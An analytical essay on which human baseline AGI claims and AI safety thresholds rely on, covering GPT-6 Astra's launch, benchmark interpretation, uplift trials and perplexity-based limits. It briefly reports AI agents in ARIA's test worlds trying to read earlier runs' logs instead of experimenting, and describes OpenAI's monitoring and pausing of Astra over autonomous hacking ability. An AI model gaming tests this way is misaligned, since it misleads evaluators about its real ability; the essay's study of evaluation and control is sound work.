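Chan answers that a model with a simple tool for running code can already solve these puzzles, so it is odd to judge the model without one. He accepts that AGI in Marcus's sense might require flawless arithmetic, but says he is interested in the kind of intelligence people have, which doesn't require it. Human intelligence does include noticing that a program would do the job better.

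### When does a human failure excuse a machine's?

If someone cites a failure as proof that a machine can't reason, a good defence is that people who can reason fail in the same way. This defence needs evidence that people fail at the same version of the task, under similar conditions and for similar reasons. Fatigue explains many human errors in long tests, but *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that an algorithm doesn't tire. A machine that makes as many errors as a tired person must be making them for another reason.

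The Tower of Hanoi failures look excusable by this standard. Models that fail to list 255 moves can explain the method and write a program that uses it, as we would expect of a competent person.

The River Crossing failure is much harder to excuse, although it got less attention. Eleven moves are too few for small errors to add up or for the model to run out of space. Chan noticed that models did much better on the three-pair puzzle when he used one of its familiar names, such as "missionaries and cannibals", instead of Apple's "actors and agents". Sometimes they gave the right answer even though their reasoning hadn't reached it, which suggests they had memorised it. People also do better on familiar puzzles, so it would be worth testing people on both versions. But if ordinary adults could solve the unfamiliar version with pencil and paper, we could reasonably conclude that those models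 lacked an ability people have.

Human error is a poor excuse for a machine's mistakes when we are deciding whether to trust it with a job. A bank wouldn't accept accounting software just because it adds as well as the average customer. It would compare the software with the best alternative, which might be a ten-line program. Marcus is right to demand reliability from a machine that does such work. But an unreliable machine could still be generally intelligent, since people are generally intelligent and often make mistakes.

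We should make the same allowances for machines as we make for people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that critics have examined machines' scores sceptically but have rarely applied the same scepticism to the human side of the comparison. If the human gets unlimited time, scrap paper and a chance to correct slips, the machine should get repeated attempts, notes and a way to check its answers.

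To be a useful standard, an idealised human also needs definite limits, such as a week of work with a notebook and a second chance at each answer. A person with unlimited time, paper and patience who never made a mistake could carry out any computer program by hand, including a language model, though a trillion steps would take about 32,000 years at one step a second. That person could do anything that any AI can do, so no machine could ever exceed the bar, and we would learn nothing about people or machines from the comparison.

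### Measuring intelligence without people

Another way to avoid these choices is to leave people out of the definition. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, tells Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". Legg's early attempt at a mathematical definition, which he developed with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the best-known alternative. It scores an agent π by adding up its results in every computable environment μ:

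intelligence of π = sum over all μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here *V* is the agent's expected total reward in the environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

*K* depends on the choice of computer, which is the problem that Legg ran into. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a market, and one computer needs 3 bits to describe the maze and 5 for the market, while another needs 5 and 3:

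| Agent | Reward in maze | Reward in market | Score on first computer | Score on second computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.113 | 0.028 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.081 | 0.138 |

Agent A is more intelligent according to the first computer and agent B according to the second, though neither has changed.

Nobody can calculate the exact score either, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight in the score, so 20 extra bits reduce the weight to about a millionth. Describing a human workplace would take vastly more than 20 bits, so a machine could score well and still be useless in an office. Chollet avoids this by limiting his definition to tasks within human experience, which makes humans the reference point again.

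The researcher Michael Timothy Bennett instead proposes an "artificial scientist", a system that can plan and carry out useful experiments. It would need its own goals, an ability to learn cause and effect, and a sense of when to stop exploring and use what it has learned. This proposal is much easier to turn into a test than Legg and Hutter's formula. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2026) has built simulated worlds in which AI agents have to discover the hidden rules. The agents sometimes tried to read the logs of earlier attempts instead of doing the experiments, so anyone running such a test has to hide those logs.

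Researchers can score a system on these worlds without testing anyone, but "scientist" is still a human occupation, and someone has to decide which experiments are useful and how hard the worlds should be. A laboratory also can't tell from the score whether the system is better than the scientists it employs. To find out, it would have to test them in the same simulated worlds.

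## How does the choice of human change the claim that AGI has arrived?

A company can announce that AGI has arrived without saying which human it matches. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back on AGI's arrival, and said, "I think it might be about this model." He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left readers to decide whether Astra qualified but added, "I think we're there", as The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports. Three days later, Jensen Huang of Nvidia made the claim without qualification, posting "AGI has arrived. Congratulations @OpenAI team", according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*.

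AGI Society replied that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Without one, nobody can show whether they were right.

### What Brockman and Huang had said before

Brockman came closest to naming a standard in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". By that standard, whether AGI has arrived depends on how many people hold each definition of it. Suppose 60 people in 100 take AGI to mean matching a typical adult and 40 take it to mean matching an expert. A model that matches a typical adult crosses most people's threshold, but if ten of the 60 switch to the expert definition, the same model no longer does.

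He had described a firmer standard on an earlier podcast. StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* quotes him as expecting an AGI that is still "jagged" but can do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. By that standard, Astra's weakest results on computer work matter more than its best results in mathematics.

In March, Huang had also declared that AGI had arrived, in a conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fortune (2026) reports that Fridman's measure was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Very few people have done that, so this standard is far above the typical expert. According to TechSpot (2026), Huang supported his March claim by pointing to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, which is much weaker evidence than a billion-dollar company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang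 has declared*, notes that Huang didn't mention Fridman's measure in September. An analyst told Roytburg that a company built that way was still hypothetical.

Nvidia sold the chips that trained Astra and put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang's claim could still be true, but these financial ties are a good reason to want a test that someone else can apply.

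### The critics used several humans too

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model a genuine advance but expected it to have many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks. He added that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. That statement doesn't distinguish tasks that AI has failed from tasks nobody has formally tested it on.

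The list is easy to misread as a test for ordinary people. Roytburg uses it to make the "well-educated adult" definition tangible, and says that such an adult can write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Hardly anyone can, and Marcus and Brundage put screenplays in their hardest group of tasks. A reader of the article could conclude that Astra falls short of an educated adult because it hasn't done something that almost no educated adult has done.

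Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, applied two very different standards to Astra in consecutive sentences. He told the Australian publication Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, and that he would eat his hat if there weren't trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. The first standard is so high that we learn little when a machine falls short of it. The second is much more interesting, but Walsh gave no example, and a fair test would also need to check that most adults can do the same things.

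In the same article, Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, questioned OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". She asked, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" She also asked under what conditions and with what tools. She concluded that no measurement is stable enough to support the claim.

AGI Society compared Astra against a long list of tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, rather than a single standard. These tests imply different human baselines. The Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home, requires something most adults can do, while the Employment Test requires doing the jobs of a whole workforce. For some older tests, such as Turing's imitation game, AGI Society could list evidence only from earlier GPT models.

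### What the work scores measure

Astra's results on office and computer work bear most directly on whether it can do what people are paid to do. OpenAI published these scores, with no human result for any of the tests:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% | not given | not given |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% | not given | not given |
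| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 26.9% | 31.4% | not given |

Astra's score of 41.4% doesn't by itself show whether it is better or worse than office workers at these tasks. If office workers would score 35% on the same tasks under the same conditions, Astra is already better than they are, but if they would score 90%, it is far behind. The score does show rapid progress, since it is more than double that of the model Astra replaced.

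The OSWorld figure is also hard to interpret because the test gives partial credit. A system that gets 73% of the way through each of ten tasks and finishes none could score the same as one that finishes seven and gets 10% of the way through the other three. An employer would much prefer the second. The figure also comes from a subset of tasks that work without internet access. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75, but there is no human time to compare them with.

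Every score in OpenAI's tables is the model's highest across all reasoning settings. That is a reasonable way to show what a model can do, but it would put a person who took the tests once at a small disadvantage.

Some of the published numbers also changed after the launch. According to TNW, a Fortune reporter compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found five altered metrics. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78% before settling at 83%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%.

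OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the surrounding software and the particular run. Two Stanford researchers suspected "benchmaxxing", which means repeating a test under different conditions until the score improves. Others thought that last-minute changes were routine. Two of Anthropic's scores on a health test went up, so not every edit favoured Astra. None of the changes that TNW describes involves the three work tests, so they affect comparisons between AI companies more than the comparison with people. But depending on when an employer read the announcement, they could have seen an error rate less than half the one OpenAI now reports.

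Astra's results at work were more mixed in independent tests. According to TNW, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its overall index, the same as its predecessor and five points behind Fable 5.1. Compared with its predecessor, Astra gained about 80 Elo points on long pieces of knowledge work but lost roughly as many on tasks weighted by economic value. On the standard Elo scale, an 80-point lead means winning about 61% of head-to-head comparisons. If the firm's ratings follow that scale, Astra would beat its predecessor about that often on the long knowledge work and lose about that often on the economically weighted tasks.

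### Has the economy noticed?

If a machine outperformed people at most paid work, the effects should eventually show up in the economy. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that the best place to look is the real interest rate, or the rate after inflation. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about one point to that rate. Real rates have risen three to four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of the rise to spending on data centres. But the release of Astra barely moved them.

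Halperin also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. He takes this as a sign that investors were disappointed.

This is indirect evidence, because interest rates reflect what investors expect, and investors could be wrong. Companies may also take years to reorganise around a machine that is already better than their staff. Still, the evidence counts somewhat against the idea that Astra had already met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

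### One model, four verdicts

The same evidence leads to different conclusions for different anchors:

| Anchor | Evidence for | Evidence against | Missing measurement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | Fills in forms, updates customer records and learns unfamiliar games | Keeps what it learns only if software stores it | Ordinary adults' scores on the work tests, and a long search for everyday weaknesses | Undecided |
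| Expert at most work | Best score in OpenAI's comparison on all three work tests | Mixed results from Artificial Analysis, and little sign of an economic effect | Professionals' scores on the same tests, across most kinds of job | Probably not met |
| Best human at each task | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, and new results on prime numbers | No known success at prize-winning books, screenplays or Nobel-calibre science | The best human result on most tasks | Not met |
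| Idealised learner | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in OpenAI's harness | 62.7% in the standard harness, and no lasting learning without stored notes | Whether it could learn a whole new trade over months | Undecided |

Whether AGI has arrived by the typical-adult standard depends partly on what counts as memory. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, observes that what Astra learned during a game "dies with the run". A manager would worry about a new employee who forgot everything each evening. But OpenAI has added a feature that lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of its work. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system remembers through its internal weights or a scratchpad is a detail, and that what matters to him is whether it learns and adapts as people would expect.

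He has a point about results, since a forgetful person with an excellent diary can do many jobs. But notes may not be enough for skills that are hard to write down, such as judging when a particular client is about to lose patience. To find out, researchers could give Astra and some new recruits the same unfamiliar job for three months and compare how much each improved.

Halperin gave GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, the much simpler task of moving his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Most adults could probably do this with less supervision, though many would be just as slow. One anecdote about an older model can't settle the typical-adult row, but comparing models with ordinary people on tasks like this would be informative.

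The strongest evidence for the best-human row comes from mathematics. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that figure to 240, and Astra then helped to lower it to 186. Astra also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years. Its contribution to these results went beyond what any mathematician had managed on those problems. The results don't show that Astra is better than the best novelist or lawyer, which this anchor also requires.

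Newer results strengthen the evidence for AGI without changing any verdict. Astra's successor has scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, AI systems can now finish software tasks that take a person about a week, and in November AI helped resolve the Riemann hypothesis. None of these results measures how accountants or office managers would do on AutomationBench. Legg's forecast later that month still left about a one-in-three chance that no AI would match typical people in every area before 2028.

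Some researchers would add a lower standard to the table. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser that we got AGI "when we started to have language". He treats generality and level of ability as separate questions, so he counts the first large language models as general even though they could barely construct an argument. By his standard, which requires no comparison with a skilled human, AGI arrived years before Astra.

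### Why an uneven machine makes the anchor matter more

If AI had the same level of ability at everything, the choice of human would affect only the date. Suppose a score of 50 in each field matches a typical adult, 80 matches an expert and 100 matches the best human. Consider three imaginary systems:

| System | Mathematics | Office work | Typical adult at both? | Expert at both? | Best human at either? |
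|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, at first | 60 | 60 | yes | no | no |
| Even, a year later | 85 | 85 | yes | yes | no |
| Uneven | 105 | 45 | no | no | yes |

A system with similar ability across tasks passes the human baselines in order. People who disagree about which baseline AGI should match can still agree that the system has passed the typical adult and is approaching the expert. If progress is fast, they may disagree about whether AGI has arrived for only a year or two.

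The uneven system is better at mathematics than every mathematician but worse at office work than a typical office worker. Someone who looks at its mathematics will find it absurd to deny that it has reached human level, but someone who asks it to run an office will find the claim absurd. A third person could average the two scores, get 75, which is comfortably above a typical adult, and call the system an AGI. More progress in mathematics wouldn't bring these three people any closer to agreement.

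Astra may be like this system. It is much better at mathematics than nearly all people, but nobody has published the comparison with office workers that would show whether its other score is 45, 60 or 85. The gap between its 97.6% in mathematics and 41.4% in office work doesn't show this, because the two tests aren't equally hard for people.

### Are the goalposts moving?

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse the sceptics of moving the goalposts. Scientific American describes the history behind this complaint. Chess seemed to require real thought until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which it mattered less in discussions of intelligence. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine real intelligence whenever a machine meets the old definition. GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test in 2025 barely made the news.

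Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has a different explanation. He says that vagueness in the definition of AGI matters more as systems get close to meeting it. Suppose four people set their bars for AGI at 40, 60, 80 and 95 on some scale. When the best system scores 10, all four agree that AGI hasn't arrived, so they have no reason to find out that they mean different things. When it scores 70, two say that AGI has arrived and two say that it hasn't. Each side may suspect the other of changing its definition, even though none of them has.

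One way to separate these explanations is to look for people who wrote down a standard and raised it after a machine had met it. Forrester accuses Marcus of something like this. Marcus helped to develop the definition based on a well-educated adult, then answered Huang with the ten tasks, several of which Forrester thinks describe superintelligence. Forrester is right that the tasks are harder. But Marcus and Brundage published them in December 2024, almost two years before Astra, and drew them from essays that Marcus had written in 2023 and 2024. Marcus already had both standards and chose the higher one for his reply, which is confusing, but he didn't create it because Astra had met the lower one.

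Marcus and Brundage have also since clarified the list. They made the obituary task harder, but they made the mathematics task easier by limiting the background material that a proof can rely on.

The charge of moving the goalposts is fairer for the Turing test. There are good reasons to doubt that the test measures intelligence, but they were already visible in 1991, when judges mistook a program that mostly repeated their own words for a human. The charge applies to anyone who treated the test as decisive for decades and discovered its flaws only after a machine passed.

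People who claim that AGI has arrived can also change the standard for it. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus and his co-authors argue that a recent case for AGI by Chen and colleagues depends on redefining what the term historically meant. Musser notes that researchers used to redraw the boundary between humans and machines to keep the two apart, whereas the leading labs are now trying to erase it.

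OpenAI has used the term AGI more loosely as its models have improved. Its charter set a demanding standard based on paid work. Information Age reports that in 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, but also suggested that it was "sort of" here. When a company stops using a definition, its claim to have reached AGI can't be tested, even if it hasn't exactly lowered its standard.

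To its credit, Forrester published its criteria in August 2025 and applied them unchanged. But its lowest stage requires only that an AI work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. Most adults can manage more than one domain, and few employers would be happy with someone who always needed close supervision. So "AGI is here", in Forrester's sense, can be true even if the machine falls well short of a typical adult.

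Irving's explanation fits the September argument better than the charge of moving the goalposts does. Most of the people involved had held different standards for years, and Astra was the first model good enough to make the differences obvious.

### When a definition carries money

A vague definition of AGI becomes a practical problem when a contract depends on it. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received special access to its technology. According to Scientific American, under the version of their agreement signed on 28 October 2025, Microsoft kept the right to be first to use OpenAI's technology in products until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Microsoft would also have rights to "post-AGI" models through 2032.

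A declaration that AGI had arrived would have ended Microsoft's first use of the technology. OpenAI could therefore gain by arguing for a low bar and Microsoft by arguing for a high one.

If such a panel had considered Astra, its members could have accepted every published score and still disagreed about whether it was AGI. They would have said yes under Agüera y Arcas's standard and probably no under the charter's wording. To compare Astra with the typical adult, they would first have had to commission the missing human tests. Their choice of standard would have decided who held valuable commercial rights.

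The panel never had to rule on Astra, because the companies had removed AGI as a trigger by the time of the launch. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack that Siegler quotes. Stratechery's interviewer had also remarked that AGI was finally out of the Microsoft agreement, and Brockman didn't correct him. He could therefore welcome everyone to the AGI era without triggering an expert review or changing Microsoft's rights.

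The term AGI can still affect what investors will pay. Walsh told Information Age that AGI is "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which in his view needs to achieve it to keep raising money. Roytburg reports that on the first day of trading after Huang's post, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%, while Nvidia's fell 2%. Investors had also just learned that OpenAI had a much better model to sell, so nobody can tell how much of CoreWeave's rise came from the claim that the model was an AGI.

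## How does the choice of human change safety thresholds?

AI companies' safety rules still depend on whether a machine matches people, although Microsoft's contract with OpenAI no longer does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and requires stronger safeguards when a model crosses one.

People have three roles in these rules:

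- **Users.** A model may give someone uplift, meaning that the person does a dangerous task better with its help than without it.
- **Workers.** A model may become able to replace someone, usually an AI researcher.
- **A reference level.** In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human ability.

If a safety rule requires safeguards once an AI system matches a human, choosing a more skilled human as the baseline can delay those safeguards, rather than only delaying when the system is called AGI.

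### Novices, engineers and superhuman scientists

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas:

| Threshold | Human named | What OpenAI must do when a model crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | a "novice" whom the model helps to create a known threat | Secure the model, and add safeguards against misuse before release |
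| Biology and chemistry, Critical | an "expert" whom it helps to develop a new one, or nobody, if it can do all the work itself | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Cybersecurity, High | nobody | Secure the model, and add safeguards before release and before large-scale use inside the company |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | nobody | Halt development, as above |
| AI self-improvement, High | a "mid-career research engineer" assisting every OpenAI researcher | Secure the model |
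| AI self-improvement, Critical | a "superhuman research-scientist" | Halt development, as above |

OpenAI's novice has a basic technical background in the field, unlike the typical adult in the argument about AGI. A trial with randomly chosen adults would test the wrong people and probably find less uplift, because many of them couldn't follow good advice.

OpenAI also ties its comparisons to fixed dates. It measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and the value of an AI engineer against its researchers' situation in 2024. This stops the baseline from rising as AI improves. Suppose 4% of novices succeed at some task with 2021 tools, and each new model adds four percentage points. The fifth model seems to add little risk compared with the fourth, but the success rate has risen from 4% to 24%. A 2021 baseline is hard to reproduce, though, because the control group needs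 the internet as it was then, and search engines now show AI-written answers by default.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar weapons threshold, which covered models that could help people with basic technical backgrounds. Its research threshold covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Both thresholds required better protection against theft of the model. The weapons threshold also required safeguards against misuse, and the research threshold required a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own.

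Google DeepMind's 2025 framework described dangerous users by their resources rather than their training, and focused on people with low to medium resources. A model would reach one of its research thresholds if it could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. When a model crossed a threshold, the framework called for tighter security and a reviewed safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

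McCaslin and colleagues write that Anthropic and OpenAI both treat automating a junior AI researcher's work as high risk, but OpenAI's text describes a mid-career engineer. An uneven model could cross OpenAI's threshold before Anthropic's, even though Anthropic's refers to a new recruit, who is easier to match. Anthropic required full automation, so one persistent weakness, such as losing track of a project after a week, would keep a model below its threshold. The same model could still cross OpenAI's by saving every researcher there as much time as a good engineer would.

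OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes an alternative test that doesn't require judging whether a model is superhuman. A model also crosses the threshold if it causes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the shorter time. This is much easier to measure than superhuman research ability, but OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator, and the company could confirm it only after research had already run at five times the normal speed for several months.

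### A threshold with no human in it

OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds describe what a model can do, without comparing it with anyone. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to cross this line. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two days before the launch, concluded that the model could do this with the right tools and access. OpenAI didn't need to know whether Astra was better than a median hacker, a top one or a team of them. This made the assessment easier, because the very best hackers are hard to recruit for a test and often work for governments.

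Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra in August, including about two weeks of training, when it suspected that the model was Critical. It also introduced monitoring that adds roughly 20% to computing costs and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI released Astra in September. This is compatible with its framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so the threshold interrupted Astra's development but did not prevent its release.

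OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building.

### Well below an expert and still a danger

If a safety threshold is set at expert level, a model can give novices dangerous uplift long before it reaches the threshold. Suppose 80% of experts can complete a difficult laboratory task, but only 2% of novices can, and a model with patchy knowledge raises the novices' success rate to 20%. The model and its users are still far below the expert baseline, but ten times as many novices now succeed. There are also many more novices than experts, so a small increase in the novices' success rate can matter more than a large increase in what experts can do.

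Beating experts on a written test does not prove that a model would help people in a laboratory. Two AI studies from 2025 show how much written and laboratory results can differ.

The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology lab work, many of which depend on images or on knowledge that people usually pick up from practice. Virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists when compared with each on the questions that person had answered.

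The experts averaged 22.1% under a strict scoring rule. Test-takers have to mark every correct statement in a list and none of the incorrect ones, so someone who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time would get a five-statement question completely right only 24% of the time. The score therefore doesn't mean that virologists are wrong about four-fifths of their work. The comparison with o3 is still fair in this respect, because the model faced the same rule.

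The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), measured uplift directly. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The study followed the basic design described in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In this design, novices attempt a safe simulation of the important steps, some with a model and some without, and researchers compare their success rates.

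Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

So a model could outscore nearly all virologists on a written test at about the time when access to such models made no clear difference to novices' work in the lab. One plausible reason is that a test question contains the relevant details, while a beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details to mention. Beginners may also ignore good advice or lack the manual skill to follow it.

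The models may still have helped. With so few successes, the margin of error on the difference is about 7.5 percentage points either way, so AI could have nearly doubled the success rate. The result is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable and can guide people through much longer tasks.

Uplift is much harder to detect when success rates are low. If a model raised the rate from 20% to 60%, researchers would need about 20 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If it raised the rate from 1% to 3%, they would need about 760 in each group. A trial of normal size would probably miss that increase, but tripling a very small risk could matter a great deal when the harm is severe.

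Companies could use both kinds of evidence in sequence, starting with a written test, which is cheap enough to give to every new model. If the model scores well below novices who have only a search engine, a trial is probably unnecessary. If it beats experts, the company should add safeguards while running the trial, because the trial takes months and the model may be released within weeks.

### Experts in a safety report

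The STREAM standard, which McCaslin and colleagues wrote for reports on chemical and biological tests, treats expert performance as the most informative baseline in many cases. Under the standard, developers should report who took a test, under what conditions, and anything that could have biased the choice of experts, such as recruiting them all from one research group. Developers should also report whether the experts answered only questions in their own field. This matters for the *Virology Capabilities Test*, where the expert average combines scores from people who answered different questions.

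Sample figures that McCaslin and colleagues invented to illustrate good reporting show how much the choice of summary can matter. Their imaginary experts average 62%, and their imaginary model gets the following scores:

| How the developer tests the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of five runs, standard setup | 47.3% |
| Best single run, standard setup | 68.8% |
| Average of five runs, better software around the model | 52.6% |
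| Best of five attempts, better software and more computing time | 63.7% |

If these figures came from a single test, the model would be below experts in two rows and above them in the other two. A company that wanted to release it quickly could truthfully report the first row. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving both the average and the maximum in most cases, because one dangerous answer could be enough to cause harm. I think reports that give the model's best result should also give the best expert's.

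McCaslin and colleagues expect most good reasons for not having an expert baseline to be of two kinds. Giving the test to people may be illegal or unreasonably expensive, or the human result may be uninformative because people find the test trivial or weaker models have already far surpassed the experts. Developers should support whichever reason they use with details, such as a cost estimate.

Evaluators also have to offer a way to interpret the score other than comparing it with human performance. They could ask a panel of specialists, before the results are known, which scores would worry them. Because the specialists judge danger instead of providing a performance to beat, they can set a threshold for a test that none of them could pass. But they may have little idea what a score of 65% would mean in practice, and the *Virology Capabilities Test* shows how poorly scores on a written test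 can predict what happens in a laboratory.

Another option is to compare the model with a more capable one that is already available. McCaslin and colleagues suggest this for developers whose models aren't at the frontier, but they warn that each model can look acceptable beside a slightly stronger one while the whole group gradually becomes dangerous.

### When tests stop giving reassurance

Companies often use tests to establish an upper bound on what a model can do. If a model can't answer basic questions about a dangerous task, it probably can't guide someone through all of it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that companies rely partly on such bounds to justify releasing their models, and that models are now passing the tests that provided them.

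A pass removes one reason to think that a model is safe, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. Given the same perfect score, one company could say that there is no evidence of danger, while another could say that it can no longer rule danger out. A framework therefore needs to state whether a company must show that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. Anthropic chose the cautious reading in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold.

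The post suggests measuring models on problems nobody has solved, such as FrontierMath's open problems. These tests would take longer to saturate, but they would be less useful for setting upper bounds on capability, because a model that fails to prove a famous conjecture might still be a very good laboratory assistant. Failure is reassuring only if the test is easier than the dangerous task, and most unsolved problems in mathematics are much harder than the things safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

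### Limiting how far AI may exceed people

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a different kind of threshold, for a model's general ability. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman call for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the two main principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each limit. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

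Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has never seen and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that could come next. Its perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a model reads a passage of four words and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product of these is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every word with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

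Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He thinks that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge amount of data, and that later training mainly puts this intelligence to use. If so, perplexity could signal new abilities that nobody has thought to test. Ordinary thresholds can't, because someone has to imagine a danger before writing a test for it.

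*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses results for 13 models on unpublished text from OpenAI's codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2 if he is using natural logarithms, as is usual. OpenAI's models would have taken about 11 months to cross that range at the earlier pace, but would take less than seven weeks at the recent one. That leaves very little time to run an uplift trial or agree on a new safeguard.

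### People are bad at predicting the next word

Constantin quotes OpenAI as calling perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". An IQ score compares a person with other people. Test designers set the average at 100, and someone who scores 130 did better than about 98% of people. Perplexity includes no such comparison, so we can't tell from a perplexity of 2 how many people a model has outperformed.

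*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compares people with language models in two experiments. In one, people guessed the next token in passages from the web, and the researchers counted the correct guesses. In the other, people judged which of two tokens was more likely to come next, and the researchers used those judgements to estimate people's perplexity. In both, people did worse than even small language models such as GPT-3 Ada, the weakest version of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered.

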